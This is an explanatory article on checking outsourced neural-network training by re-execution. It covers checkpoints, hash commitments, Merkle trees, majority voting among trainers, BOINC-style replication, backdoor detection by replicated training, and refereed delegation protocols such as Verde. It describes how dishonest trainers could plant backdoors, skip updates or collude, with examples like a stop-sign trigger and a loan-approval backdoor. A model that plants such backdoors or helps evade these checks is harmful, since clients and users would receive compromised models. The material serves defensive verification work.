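# Verifying outsourced training by re-execution: replication, refereed delegation and hardware nondeterminism

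## Outsourced training and what re-running it can establish

In outsourced training, a client pays a trainer to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each computed from a batch of example data. Training large models takes hardware that most organisations do not own, so the client sends the trainer data and training instructions and gets weights back, without directly seeing how they were computed. One way to check the trainer's work is verification by re-execution, in which somebody runs all or part of the training again and compares the results with the trainer's.

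*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that hires a trainer to fine-tune (train further) a language model with 70 billion weights on the start-up's own teaching material. The trainer could secretly add data that spreads misinformation, make the model push a political agenda on certain prompts, or stop training early to save electricity.

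Services of this kind are in commercial use. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker as a service to which the client brings the data, the training loop and the rewards. According to the company's *What is Tinker?*, the client's script runs on an ordinary processor and issues calls such as forward_backward() and optim_step(), while the heavy computation happens on the company's internal clusters. An honest service and a dishonest one could look much the same to the client through such an interface.

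### Three kinds of misconduct

A trainer can cheat in three ways. The first is to do too little work and bill for the full job, by skipping updates, shrinking the batches, computing at lower precision than agreed or starting from a cheaper base model. The second is to do all the work but with undeclared data, a different learning rate or tampered updates. The third is to plant a backdoor. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) counts forging training records as a separate attack, but forged records mostly serve to cover up one of these three.

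A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a secret property chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a street-sign detector that misclassified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a yellow Post-it note was stuck to it. The detector's accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Good test scores do not rule out a backdoor, because the client's test inputs almost never contain the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer can turn any refusal into an approval by changing the last few digits of the requested amount, and could sell this method to applicants.

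Inspecting the weights more closely may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain learning algorithms no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later proved a similar result for a class of deep networks, which holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power. These results are probably the best reason to check the training process as well as the finished model.

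### Training as a chain of states

Let $S_t$ be the state of training after step $t$. It consists of the weights and the internal values of the optimizer, the rule that turns error signals into weight changes. One training step takes this state and the next batch $x_{t+1}$ and produces the next state:

$$S_{t+1} = T(S_t, x_{t+1})$$

$T$ stands for a forward pass (compute the model's outputs and their error), a backward pass (compute how the error depends on each weight) and the optimizer update. A whole run is a chain $S_0 \to S_1 \to \dots \to S_N$. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a state machine in this sense.

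Anyone who has a saved state, called a checkpoint, and the batches that follow it can therefore re-execute training from that point instead of from the beginning. This is called a replay. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that was trained for 80,957 steps, with a checkpoint published every 100 steps so that many volunteers can each check a different part. To check step 43,250, an auditor can load the checkpoint from step 43,200 and run 50 steps.

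A checkpoint has to hold more than the model's weights. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, and each update depends on them. Xia and colleagues also store the step counters, the state of the random-number generator, and the current positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If any of these is missing, training will resume on a different path, even though the weights may look plausible.

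The delivered model is the output of the agreed computation if $S_0$ is the agreed starting point, every transition is correct, and $S_N$ contains the delivered weights. A complete check has to cover all three conditions. If a trainer skips the update at step 51 but computes every later step correctly, replaying steps 60 to 100 will not reveal the error, because each of those steps is a correct computation from a wrong state. To check the ends of the chain, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires the first recorded state to match the agreed initial model and the last to match the delivered one. It also makes the end of each recorded interval the same object as the start of the next, so the trainer cannot swap states between intervals.

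### What the parties must fix in advance

A replay means something only if client and trainer have pinned down $T$ and the sequence of batches. The result is the declared procedure, and it has to cover more than a typical recipe does:

- The starting weights. As Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, point out, two runs of one procedure from different random starting weights end at different and equally valid models.
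- The data, their preprocessing and their order. With ordinary data-loading software the order changes with the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues instead defined one stream of text, computed from the seed and the list of data files, which stays the same on any cluster.
- The random seeds and the generator that uses them. A processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences from the same seed with their standard generators.
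- The code, the library versions and the settings, including the loss function, batch size, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule. Xia and colleagues went as far as naming the exact revision of the base model and of the dataset.
- The numerical precision of every part. OPEN-1B keeps its weights in 16-bit numbers and Adam's averages in 32-bit numbers, and an auditor who used 16 bits for both would soon drift away from the original.
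- The parallel layout. OPEN-1B ran on 48 GPUs, in six machines of eight. Each GPU added up gradients (the error signals from the backward pass) over its own small batches, then the machine combined the sums of its eight GPUs, then the six machines combined theirs. An auditor with a single device has to perform these additions in the same order.

For reinforcement learning, the trainer also has to log the rollouts, which are outputs the model generates as training material, and their scores. A program scores the rollouts, and the optimizer shifts the weights towards those that scored well. Because the model writes the batch for each step, a single differently sampled word gives a different batch. The auditor therefore takes the logged rollouts and scores as given. Such a replay confirms that the updates follow from the logged rollouts, but checking that the model at that step produced them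 requires re-running the sampling.

Architecture and settings usually come from trial and error, so the right procedure is often unknown in advance. Nguyen and colleagues therefore separate exploration from verification. The researcher experiments freely, then posts a full specification of one candidate run and repeats that run for verification. This seems workable, though the check covers only the posted run, not the search that led to it.

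### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The parties compare hashes of training states because thousands of full states would be too large to send back and forth. A model with 8 billion weights at 32 bits each takes 32 gigabytes, and Adam's averages add another 64.

A hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short value, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash. A trainer who publishes $H(S_t)$ therefore commits to $S_t$. When the trainer later reveals the state, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one. Xia and colleagues also mix a secret random value into each hash, which stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents.

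To commit to many states with one value, the trainer builds a Merkle tree. Take four checkpoints $C_1$ to $C_4$. The trainer hashes each of them, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left:

$$h_i = H(C_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad r = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

The sign $\|$ means that one value is written after the other. The trainer publishes only the root $r$. If an auditor later asks for $C_3$, the trainer sends it with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor computes $h_3$ from $C_3$, then $h_{34}$ from $h_3$ and $h_4$, then the root from $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$, and compares it with the published $r$. To pass off a different $C_3$, the trainer would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The proof grows by one hash each time the number of items doubles, so a tree over all 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B would need 17 hashes per proof, or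 544 bytes.

In the protocols of Xia and colleagues and of Su and colleagues, the trainer commits to a training record before a random draw decides which parts to check. This order matters as much as the mathematics, because it prevents the trainer from repairing the record after learning which parts will be checked.

A commitment fixes what the trainer claims but is no evidence that the claim is true. A trainer can hash 80,957 invented checkpoints about as easily as real ones, and only re-execution will show that they are invented.

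### Who checks, and whom the client has to trust

Besides the client and the trainer, many schemes include an auditor, which has enough hardware to replay all or part of the run, and a referee, which has little computing power and decides which side of a dispute is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues call the referee a judge and assume it can compute perhaps one pass through the training data. In the design of Arun and colleagues, the referee recomputes at most a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and the client can act as the referee.

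Every scheme still needs someone to be trustworthy, and the schemes differ mainly in who. The weakest requirement is that one party among $n$ is honest. Arun and colleagues meet it by having several trainers do the same job, with a referee who ends up with the correct result if any of them is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee still picks one of their outputs, and it is wrong. Su and colleagues need an honest majority, because a committee replays selected parts of the training and votes, so three corrupt members in a committee of five can pass a fraudulent run. Other schemes rely on trusted hardware, a chip that shields the program from the chip's owner and signs a statement about what ran. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the client loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

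A cryptographic proof of correct training would remove the need for an honest party, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training run itself. Replay takes far less computation but reduces confidentiality, because whoever replays a stretch of training has to see the data and weights involved.

### What a matching replay proves

If an auditor replays every step from the agreed start to the delivered weights and every state matches, the declared procedure produced those weights, with no undeclared data, skipped updates or edited weights. If the auditor replays only some intervals, the conclusion covers only those. Even a full match does not prove that the trainer did the computation, as Xia and colleagues note. A trainer who copied the states from someone else's honest run would also pass.

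Reproducing the training run also doesn't show that the model is safe. If the client's own dataset contains poisoned examples, a faithful trainer will train on them and a faithful auditor will reproduce the damage bit for bit. Xia and colleagues exclude from their scope harmful data that the parties agreed on in advance. Donaghy and colleagues claim only that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present, not that there are none. The agreed randomness deserves the same suspicion as the agreed data, because in some of the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

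All of this assumes that two honest executions give the same numbers, but often they do not. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic library settings. The runs still diverged because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and round differently. Comparing hashes makes the problem worse, since changing the last bit of one weight out of billions produces a completely different hash. An auditor who compares hashes therefore cannot tell an honest trainer using a different type of GPU from a dishonest one.

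## Giving the same job to several trainers

A client who cannot re-run the training can pay several trainers to run it. In plain replication, the client sends the same declared procedure to $k$ trainers. Each executes the whole run and returns a hash of its final state. The client accepts the hash that more than half of them returned, downloads the weights from one trainer in that group and checks them against the hash. The client does almost no computation but has to pay for $k$ full runs.

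If two trainers disagree, the client knows that something went wrong but not who is at fault, so a vote needs at least three trainers. Arun and colleagues call voting the naive approach because it is safe only while honest trainers are in the majority. Tolerating $f$ dishonest trainers takes $2f+1$ trainers in total, so a client needs three to tolerate one cheat and five to tolerate two.

### How much a vote helps

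Suppose for now that honest trainers always produce the same bits, and that each trainer is dishonest with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that cheats are in the majority is

$$P_3 = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3, \qquad P_5 = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

for three and five trainers. The last row of the table drops the assumption of independence.

| Chance that a given trainer is dishonest | Dishonest majority among three | Dishonest majority among five |
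|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 10%, half of it from a shared cause | 5.8% | 5.1% |

Voting works well when most trainers are honest anyway. At 40% it barely helps, and above 50% extra trainers make the result worse.

These figures are too pessimistic when trainers cheat independently. Cheating trainers can win the vote only by returning the same wrong hash, and two who plant different backdoors will not do so. The client then sees three different hashes and no majority, so it has lost its money but has not accepted a bad model.

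Shared causes are more dangerous. In the last row, there is a 5% chance that one event corrupts every trainer in the same way. Otherwise each trainer cheats independently with probability 5.3%, so any single trainer is still dishonest 10% of the time. Going from three trainers to five barely reduces the risk, and no number of trainers brings it below 5%. The client gets no warning when the shared event happens, because the corrupted trainers return matching hashes.

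### Where shared failures come from

The most obvious reason several trainers would return the same wrong result is collusion. In an open marketplace, the colluding trainers may be one company registered under several names. Szajda, Lawson and Owen, in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations*, call collusion a significant disadvantage of assigning tasks redundantly, and propose a way of distributing tasks that resists it better while using fewer resources.

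Trainers who have no contact with each other can also produce the same wrong result. If they rent GPUs in the same data centre, one corrupt operator can tamper with all their runs. If they install the same compromised software library, they will all honestly compute the same wrong weights. Comparing hashes makes this more likely, because trainers generally need the same library versions to get bit-identical results. And if they all download their data from a supplier who has poisoned it, they will all agree on the poisoned model.

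A client should therefore care at least as much about who owns the trainers and where their machines are located as about how many trainers there are.

### Copying, and committing before revealing

A lazy trainer can wait until another trainer has published its hash and then send the same one. The client then pays for two computations but gets only one. If the first trainer was dishonest, its wrong hash also gets a second vote, and the copier may not know that the hash is wrong.

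The remedy is to make everybody commit to a result before anybody reveals one. Trainer $i$ computes the hash $h_i$ of its final state, picks a secret random value $r_i$ and sends the client

$$c_i = H(\text{name}_i \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, h_i)$$

by a deadline. Once the client holds all $k$ commitments, the trainers reveal $r_i$ and $h_i$, and the client recomputes each $c_i$. A copier cannot work out $h_i$ from $c_i$. Repeating the other trainer's $c_i$ fails as well, because it contains the wrong name. The random value again prevents anyone from testing guesses. In the protocol of Arun and colleagues, too, a trainer may answer with a binding commitment in place of the output.

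This stops trainers from copying each other's work unless they collude, in which case they can share the weights privately before the deadline. The client can make collusion more laborious by also asking for the root of a Merkle tree over all the checkpoints. Computing the root requires the whole training record, so a trainer who received only the final weights could not do it.

### What volunteer computing found

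Scientific projects have for years used replication on machines they had no reason to trust. BOINC is software that research projects use to send computing jobs to volunteers' devices. According to *BOINC* (2019), a project with no better way to check results can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the outputs if they agree. If they differ, the project sends out a third copy, and continues until enough results agree or it reaches a limit.

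The platform's designers also had to deal with cheats who wanted credit for work they had not done. In a search for prime numbers, nearly every job has the same answer, so a cheat who always returns that answer will usually match an honest machine. The suggested fix is to make the program output something that depends on its intermediate results.

Replication at least halves a project's computing capacity, but BOINC can recover most of the lost capacity. The server counts how many consecutive jobs each machine has completed correctly. Once the count passes a threshold, the server replicates that machine's jobs only occasionally, and less often as the count grows. This suits projects that hand out many small jobs, ideally of about an hour each. It would probably work badly for outsourced training, because a trainer could build up a good record on low-value jobs and then cheat on a valuable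 one.

Even honest machines returned slightly different results, all of them valid, because they used different processors and mathematical libraries. When small differences stay small, a project can supply its own test of whether two results are close enough. But physical simulations are often unstable, so a tiny early difference grows until the final results no longer resemble each other.

For these cases BOINC has homogeneous redundancy, which *Homogeneous Redundancy* (Taufer, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) presented as a way to protect the integrity of molecular simulations. The project sorts computers into classes whose members compute identical results for its program. Once one computer has received a job, the server sends further copies only to computers in the same class. A coarse sorting uses the operating system and processor manufacturer, and a finer one also uses the processor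 model. The project can then compare results by strict equality, according to BOINC's current documentation, *Homogeneous Redundancy*.

The administrator of one Italian project reported this problem to its volunteers in *Validation problems (update)* (valterc, 2014). Results from Windows computers differed slightly from those of other machines and failed validation, although both were correct. The project split its computers into Windows and non-Windows classes and kept its bit-by-bit comparison.

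Even when machines are sorted by processor and operating system, one copy of a job can run on a GPU and another on a CPU. BOINC's *Homogeneous App Version* describes a separate setting that prevents this by making all copies of a job use the same version of the program.

### Requiring one GPU model

The equivalent for neural networks is to require every trainer to use the same model of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues found that this works, at least on a small scale. When they trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned a language model with 117 million, repeated runs on the same GPU architecture gave identical results. They did have to replace the standard random-number function behind dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, because the function's output varied on long inputs even with a fixed seed.

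Requiring every trainer to use the same GPU model makes their results comparable but shrinks the pool of possible checkers. Suppose twelve companies offer training and split evenly over four GPU models. A majority vote among all twelve could tolerate five cheats. A job tied to one GPU model has only three possible trainers and tolerates one. Those three also share a chip design and probably its drivers, so their failures are less independent. A client who becomes suspicious years later would have to find somebody who still runs that hardware. BOINC projects could accept this kind of restriction because a class of matching machines could still contain many volunteers, but the market for large training runs has far fewer participants.

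### Comparing behaviour instead of bits

Trainers with different hardware can still be checked against one another if the client compares how their models behave. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD). It relies on the idea that honest trainers all teach their models the same task, while a cheating trainer must also teach its model a backdoor, which pushes the update in a different direction.

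One primary trainer performs the whole run in stretches of, say, 2,000 steps, and the client downloads the weights after each stretch. For randomly chosen stretches, the client also sends the starting weights and the instructions to all the other trainers. It then measures the distance between every pair of models trained on that stretch, which started from the same point and should have learned the same thing.

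The distance measure, called Zest, compares how two models behave. For each reference image, the client hides random segments and records how each model labels the results. It then fits a simple linear model to each model's labels, and the coefficients show how much each segment contributes to the decision. The coefficients from all the images form a vector, the model's signature, and the distance between two models is the distance between their signatures.

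In the main experiment, eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each with a different attack or trigger, trained an image classifier. The sixteen models form 120 pairs, and in 28 of these both models came from honest servers. The distances between models in those 28 pairs were close to one another, while the other distances varied widely. The client does not know which pairs are honest, but if it assumes that at least half the servers are, it can sort the distances, find the 28 consecutive ones with the smallest spread, and treat them as the honest group. A statistical test then checks whether the distances from the primary trainer's model to seven of the others fit that group. Over 15 experiments with 16 servers each, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server as malicious.

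Comparing the weights directly would be simpler but easier to fool. If a cheating trainer uses a very low learning rate, their weights stay close to the starting weights and so resemble everyone else's, even if the model's behaviour has changed. Zest withstood this attack, as well as one in which the attacker trained a separate clean model and trained the backdoored one to imitate it on masked images. However, a later attack by Su and colleagues succeeded against an RTTD-style check 64% of the time.

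RTTD doesn't always need an honest majority. As Jia and colleagues added servers, the honest share needed for 95% accuracy fell from 75% to 27%, as long as about six servers were honest. Models with different backdoors differ from one another as much as from the honest servers' models, so they never form a tight group. This advantage disappears when the cheating servers collude. With three servers, the client gave each the same job five times, and the malicious one returned five identical backdoored models. RTTD still caught it, but only because ten of the fifteen models came from honest servers.

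The method has other limits:

- It judges one stretch at a time. If the model already had a backdoor when the stretch began, honest trainers pass the test, and rightly so, but the backdoor stays.
- Replicating one of 45 stretches on 15 extra servers adds a third to the cost of training, and has only a 1 in 45 chance of covering a given step. Jia and colleagues reply that a backdoor planted briefly tends to fade as training continues.
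- A learning rate ten times higher spread the honest models so far apart that the client could no longer find their group.
- Zest needs a model that sorts inputs into classes. It worked on a classifier of news texts, but Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable distance for models that generate text or images.

The verifier can train the comparison models itself instead of using rival trainers. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), a consumer protection authority trains a pool of clean and deliberately poisoned models for a test task. It then orders the same task from a commercial provider and uses the pool to judge whether the returned model is clean. Providers gain nothing by colluding, because the authority doesn't rely on a vote among them. But the authority needs the hardware to train the pool, and its verdict covers only the test order. A provider that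 recognises the authority can return a clean model for that order alone.

### When the honest trainer is outvoted

Majority voting ignores useful information. If two colluding trainers return the same wrong hash and an honest trainer returns the correct one, the client accepts the wrong hash, even though the honest trainer has every intermediate state of a correct run and could show where the others departed from it.

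If the client could tell which of two disagreeing trainers was right, one honest trainer would be enough, and two trainers could replace three. If each trainer is independently dishonest with probability $p$ = 10%, both of two trainers are dishonest 1% of the time, while a majority of three is dishonest 2.8% of the time. Two trainers also cost a third less than three. Refereed delegation is meant to let the client settle such disagreements. Two runs that start from the same state and end in different ones must first diverge at some step, and at least one trainer computed that step incorrectly. The difficulty is finding and checking that step without repeating the training.

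## How refereed delegation finds the first disputed step

Suppose trainers A and B start from the same agreed state and deliver different weights. Let $A_0, \dots, A_N$ be the states that A claims to have passed through, and $B_0, \dots, B_N$ those that B claims. The two lists agree at the start and disagree at the end, so there is a smallest number $i$ for which

$$A_{i-1} = B_{i-1}, \qquad A_i \neq B_i$$

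Both trainers claim to have applied training step $i$ to the same state and batch, but they report different results. The step function $T$ has only one result for a given input, so at least one of them is wrong, and anyone can find out which by recomputing the step. An honest trainer cannot fail this check, because every transition it reports is correct.

Even if B invented its intermediate states or copied A's for most of the run, its list of states must lead from the agreed start to the wrong weights, so at least one step must be incorrect. The referee can use any two neighbouring states where the trainers agree on the earlier one and disagree on the later one, even if this isn't their first disagreement.

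### From refereed games to blockchains

Complexity theorists call this kind of contest a refereed game. Two powerful parties argue for opposite answers before a referee who could not work out the answer alone. *Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) studied how much such a referee can decide. According to the summary in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, a referee with polynomial time and many turns of questioning can settle any problem solvable in exponential time. With only one party trying to convince it, the same referee can settle only problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most researchers believe to be a smaller class.

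*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) adapts the idea for cloud clients. The client gives the same computation to several servers and gets the right answer if at least one of them is honest. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation, and the only cryptography needed is a hash function. The prototype, Quin, ran ordinary Windows programs on live clouds. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also contains a single-round protocol, but only for a class of highly parallel computations.

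*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how the many-round protocol handles an ordinary program. The state is the contents of the computer's memory and registers, and each party builds a Merkle tree over it and uses the root as the state's hash. The referee asks both parties for the root at the halfway point. If the roots match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed range until a single instruction remains. That instruction reads and writes only a few words of memory, so one party sends those words with their Merkle proofs, and the referee executes the instruction and computes the new root. For a program with $t$ instructions, $s$ words of memory and hashes of size $k$, the referee's work is proportional to $k \log t + k \log s$, where the first term comes from the search and the second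 from the Merkle proofs.

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, trace the setting back to a 1988 paper by Feige and co-authors. They also mention a related approach in AI safety research called debate, in which competing AI systems argue before a weaker judge. They note that the known protocols for refereed delegation suit only deterministic, fully specified computations whose inputs the referee can read in full.

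A blockchain is well suited to act as the referee. It is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and on Ethereum every one of them repeats every calculation, which makes the results trustworthy but limits the network to small calculations. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, independently arrived at essentially the same game as Canetti and colleagues and built their system Truebit around it. A Solver posts a result, a Challenger may dispute it, and the Ethereum network referees disputes. In each round the Solver posts $c$ state hashes, evenly spaced over the disputed stretch, and the Challenger names the first one it rejects. A search over $t$ steps takes $\log t / \log c$ rounds. For a billion steps, $c = 2$ means 30 rounds and 60 hashes, while $c = 32$ means 6 rounds and 192 hashes.

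Teutsch and Reitwießner did not want to rely on one honest participant. They argue that probably nobody in an open network will keep checking other people's work for free, so Truebit pays people to look for errors. A client who pays two known companies to do the whole job has less to worry about, though each company must still expect to lose something if it cheats.

The idea then spread to optimistic rollups, which execute transactions off the blockchain and use it only to settle contested results. Arun and colleagues name Arbitrum and Optimism as examples. *opML* (2024) applies the same game to machine learning. It treats the model's computation as a sequence of instructions on a virtual machine, and a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, checks the one disputed instruction.

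### What one honest trainer guarantees

Verde, by Arun and colleagues, adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. If $k$ trainers return $k$ different results and one trainer is honest, the referee accepts the honest result and obtains proof that each of the other $k-1$ made a false claim.

If all $k$ trainers are dishonest, the referee still convicts $k-1$ of them and accepts the remaining trainer's wrong result. Suppose A and B both apply the same tampered update at step 50, and B also skips the update at step 300. Their states first differ at step 300, which A computed correctly. The referee therefore convicts B and accepts A's weights, including the damage from step 50, which it never checked because A and B agreed there.

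If A and B return the same wrong weights, no dispute arises. Shared causes of failure are therefore as dangerous here as in a majority vote, and perhaps more so, because a client who relies on the guarantee will probably hire only two trainers.

### Narrowing the dispute to one training step

A training run is deterministic and fully specified if the parties have fixed the declared procedure and their machines round identically. Protocols designed for ordinary programs still suit it poorly, because a single training step runs an enormous number of instructions in parallel on a GPU. Verde therefore searches first for the disputed training step and then for the disputed operation within it.

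Hashing the states of a large model also takes time. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, Arun and colleagues needed under a second to hash the weights and Adam's averages for a model with 66 million weights, around 2.5 seconds for one billion and around 15 seconds for eight billion. At that speed, hashing every state of the largest model over 8,000 steps would take about 33 hours. Verde's trainers instead save and hash a few states during training, and produce more only if there is a dispute.

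Take a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints per level, and suppose that B skipped the update at step 5,293.

1. During training, A and B each save and hash their state every 400 steps. Their final hashes differ, so both send the referee all 20. The hashes match up to step 5,200 and differ at step 5,600.
2. Both trainers load their saved state from step 5,200, re-run the next 400 steps and send a hash for every 20th step. These match up to step 5,280 and differ at step 5,300.
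3. Both trainers go back to step 5,280, re-run 20 steps and send a hash for each one. The hashes match at step 5,292 and differ at step 5,293.

Each trainer has re-executed 400 + 20 = 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run, and has sent 60 hashes, which total less than two kilobytes. B could avoid re-executing the steps by inventing hashes, but these would only lead the referee to a different false step.

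In general, with $N$ intervals per level, a trainer re-runs one interval, which is $1/N$ of the run, then $1/N$ of that interval, and so on. The total share is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1/N}{1 - 1/N} = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

This gives 5.26% for $N = 20$ and 1.01% for $N = 100$. The example's figure is slightly lower because its search ends after two re-runs. Even with a dispute, two trainers together do about 2.1 times the work of a single run, while the smallest useful majority vote takes three full runs.

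Binary search is the case $N = 2$, for which the formula gives 100%. A trainer who has kept no intermediate states computes 4,000 steps to reach the first midpoint, 2,000 to reach the next, then 1,000, and so on, and has repeated the whole training run by the end of 13 rounds. Binary search needs fewer hashes, but sending hashes takes almost no bandwidth, while training steps take a lot of computation. Arun and colleagues therefore send all the hashes of a level in one message.

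Storing more training states reduces the number of steps that must be re-run. The table shows this trade-off for 8,000 steps and a model with eight billion weights, where one full state takes 96 gigabytes.

| Intervals per level | Rounds | Steps re-executed | States saved during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | about 8,000 (100%) | 2 (0.2 TB) |
| 20 | 3 | 420 (5.25%) | 20 (1.9 TB) |
| 90 | 2 | 89 (1.1%) | 90 (8.6 TB) |

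Arun and colleagues give lower storage figures for this size of model, a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100, but they count only the weights. Storing Adam's averages as well triples the amount. Storing two terabytes is still cheap compared with training a model of this size, and the trainers can delete the saved states once the client accepts the result.

### Narrowing the step to one operator

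The referee now knows that the dispute is about step 5,293. It could recompute the whole step, but for the eight-billion-weight model it would have to download 96 gigabytes and have even more memory than that. Verde's second phase therefore divides the step into operators. An operator is one mathematical operation, such as matrix multiplication, on whole arrays of numbers called tensors.

Software commonly represents a neural network as a computational graph, in which each node is an operator and each arrow carries a tensor from one operator to another. This graph covers only the forward pass. Verde adds nodes for the backward pass, which standard software can derive automatically, and for the optimizer update. It also adds nodes where training data and values from the last checkpoint enter. The extended graph covers one whole training step. All parties sort its nodes into the same order,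 with each node after those whose results it uses.

For each node, a trainer writes a record with five entries:

- the nodes that supply its inputs;
- the nodes that receive its outputs;
- the operator and its settings;
- a hash of each input tensor;
- a hash of each output tensor.

Each trainer hashes every record and sends the referee the list of hashes. The referee looks for the first position where the two lists differ and asks both trainers for the full record there.

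This works only if B cannot change its account between the two phases. Suppose the checkpoint hash covered only the weights and Adam's averages. B could claim a wrong state after step 5,293 in the first phase, then send the node hashes of an honest computation in the second. Its list would match A's, so the referee would have two different results but no node on which the trainers disagree.

To rule this out, Arun and colleagues define the checkpoint hash as the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the node hashes of the step that led to the checkpoint. The referee computes the root of each list it receives and compares it with the checkpoint hash from the first phase, so B has to send the list it already committed to. Because A and B gave different roots, their lists must differ somewhere.

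The root still commits each trainer to its new weights, because the records of the update nodes contain the hashes of the new tensors. It also allows a short proof that a particular tensor belongs to the checkpoint, which the referee may need later. But two trainers who reach identical weights through different operators will have different checkpoint hashes, so the parties have to agree on the graph in advance, down to the individual operator.

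### How the referee decides

The referee now holds two records for the same node, and everything before that node matches. The records can differ in the graph structure, an input hash or an output hash.

A difference in structure means the trainers report different operators, settings or connections. The referee can look up the right version in the model the client ordered, without computing anything. B would lose this way if it truthfully recorded its skipped update as an operator that copies the old weights.

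If the trainers' hashes for an input differ, the referee checks where the tensor came from. If it came from the last checkpoint, the referee asks both trainers for a Merkle proof, which only the trainer with the genuine tensor can supply because both agree on that checkpoint's hash. If it came from an earlier node, the referee asks for that node's record, on which the trainers also agree, and checks which trainer's hash is among the outputs. If it is training data, the referee can consult the client's dataset. A trainer who used a poisoned batch would probably lose at this point, before the referee had computed anything other than hashes.

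In the last case, only an output hash differs, so both trainers claim to have run the same operator on the same inputs but report different results. This happens if B claims to have performed the normal update but reports unchanged weights. The referee gets the input tensors from either trainer, checks them against the hashes, runs the operator and hashes the result.

Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operator takes a hundredth of the computation and communication of a full step. The largest operator in most language models is the matrix multiplication in the attention layers that compares every word of a text with every other. The referee can split it into a series of smaller multiplications that each need dozens of megabytes of memory.

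A referee as weak as a smart contract can go further. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe a game for a disputed matrix product $R = PQ$. The Challenger names an entry $r_{ij}$ that it considers wrong and lists the partial sums that lead to its own value:

$$d_0 = 0, \qquad d_m = d_{m-1} + p_{im}\,q_{mj} \quad (m = 1, \dots, n)$$

The referee checks only that $d_n$ differs from the Solver's $r_{ij}$. To defend its result, the Solver must identify a value of $m$ for which the equation fails. The referee then performs one multiplication and one addition to determine who is wrong. The parties must also agree beforehand on the order of the additions.

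### What the referee needs

Arun and colleagues assume that the referee has the model's graph, its starting weights and the training data. In the example above, the referee then receives 60 checkpoint hashes and one list of node hashes from each trainer, two node records, and at most the inputs of one operator. It never receives most of the trained weights, whereas an auditor who replays a stretch of training needs the complete state.

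The referee and all honest trainers must also compute exactly the same bits, because otherwise rounding differences can hide fraud and cause false accusations. Suppose A is honest but A and B use different types of GPU. Rounding may make their states differ after step 1, in which case the referee examines that step. It convicts whichever trainer rounds differently from its own machine, which may well be A, and never examines step 5,293, where B skipped an update.

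Verde relies on RepOps, a library that makes every supported GPU add numbers in the same order. In the version Arun and colleagues published, RepOps produced matching results only if each trainer used a single GPU, which excluded the large runs where a client would most want a referee. *TAO* (2025) runs a search similar to Verde's but ignores differences below a tolerance, and Srivastava and colleagues have an auditor copy the trainer's rounding decisions.

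### More than two trainers

With more than two trainers, the simplest method settles disputes one at a time. Nehab and Teixeira describe the version by Canetti and colleagues, in which the referee looks for a step before which all remaining parties agree and after which at least two disagree. The referee checks that step, removes every party that got it wrong and starts again. Each pass removes at least one party, so $p$ parties need at most $p$ passes.

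This is acceptable for three or four trainers but not for an open marketplace, where one attacker can register under hundreds of names. Against 300 false identities with 300 different results, an honest trainer who re-runs 5.25% of the job in each dispute would do almost 16 times the work of the original run. A knockout tournament with the same 301 participants has nine rounds, so the honest trainer would re-run less than half the job in total.

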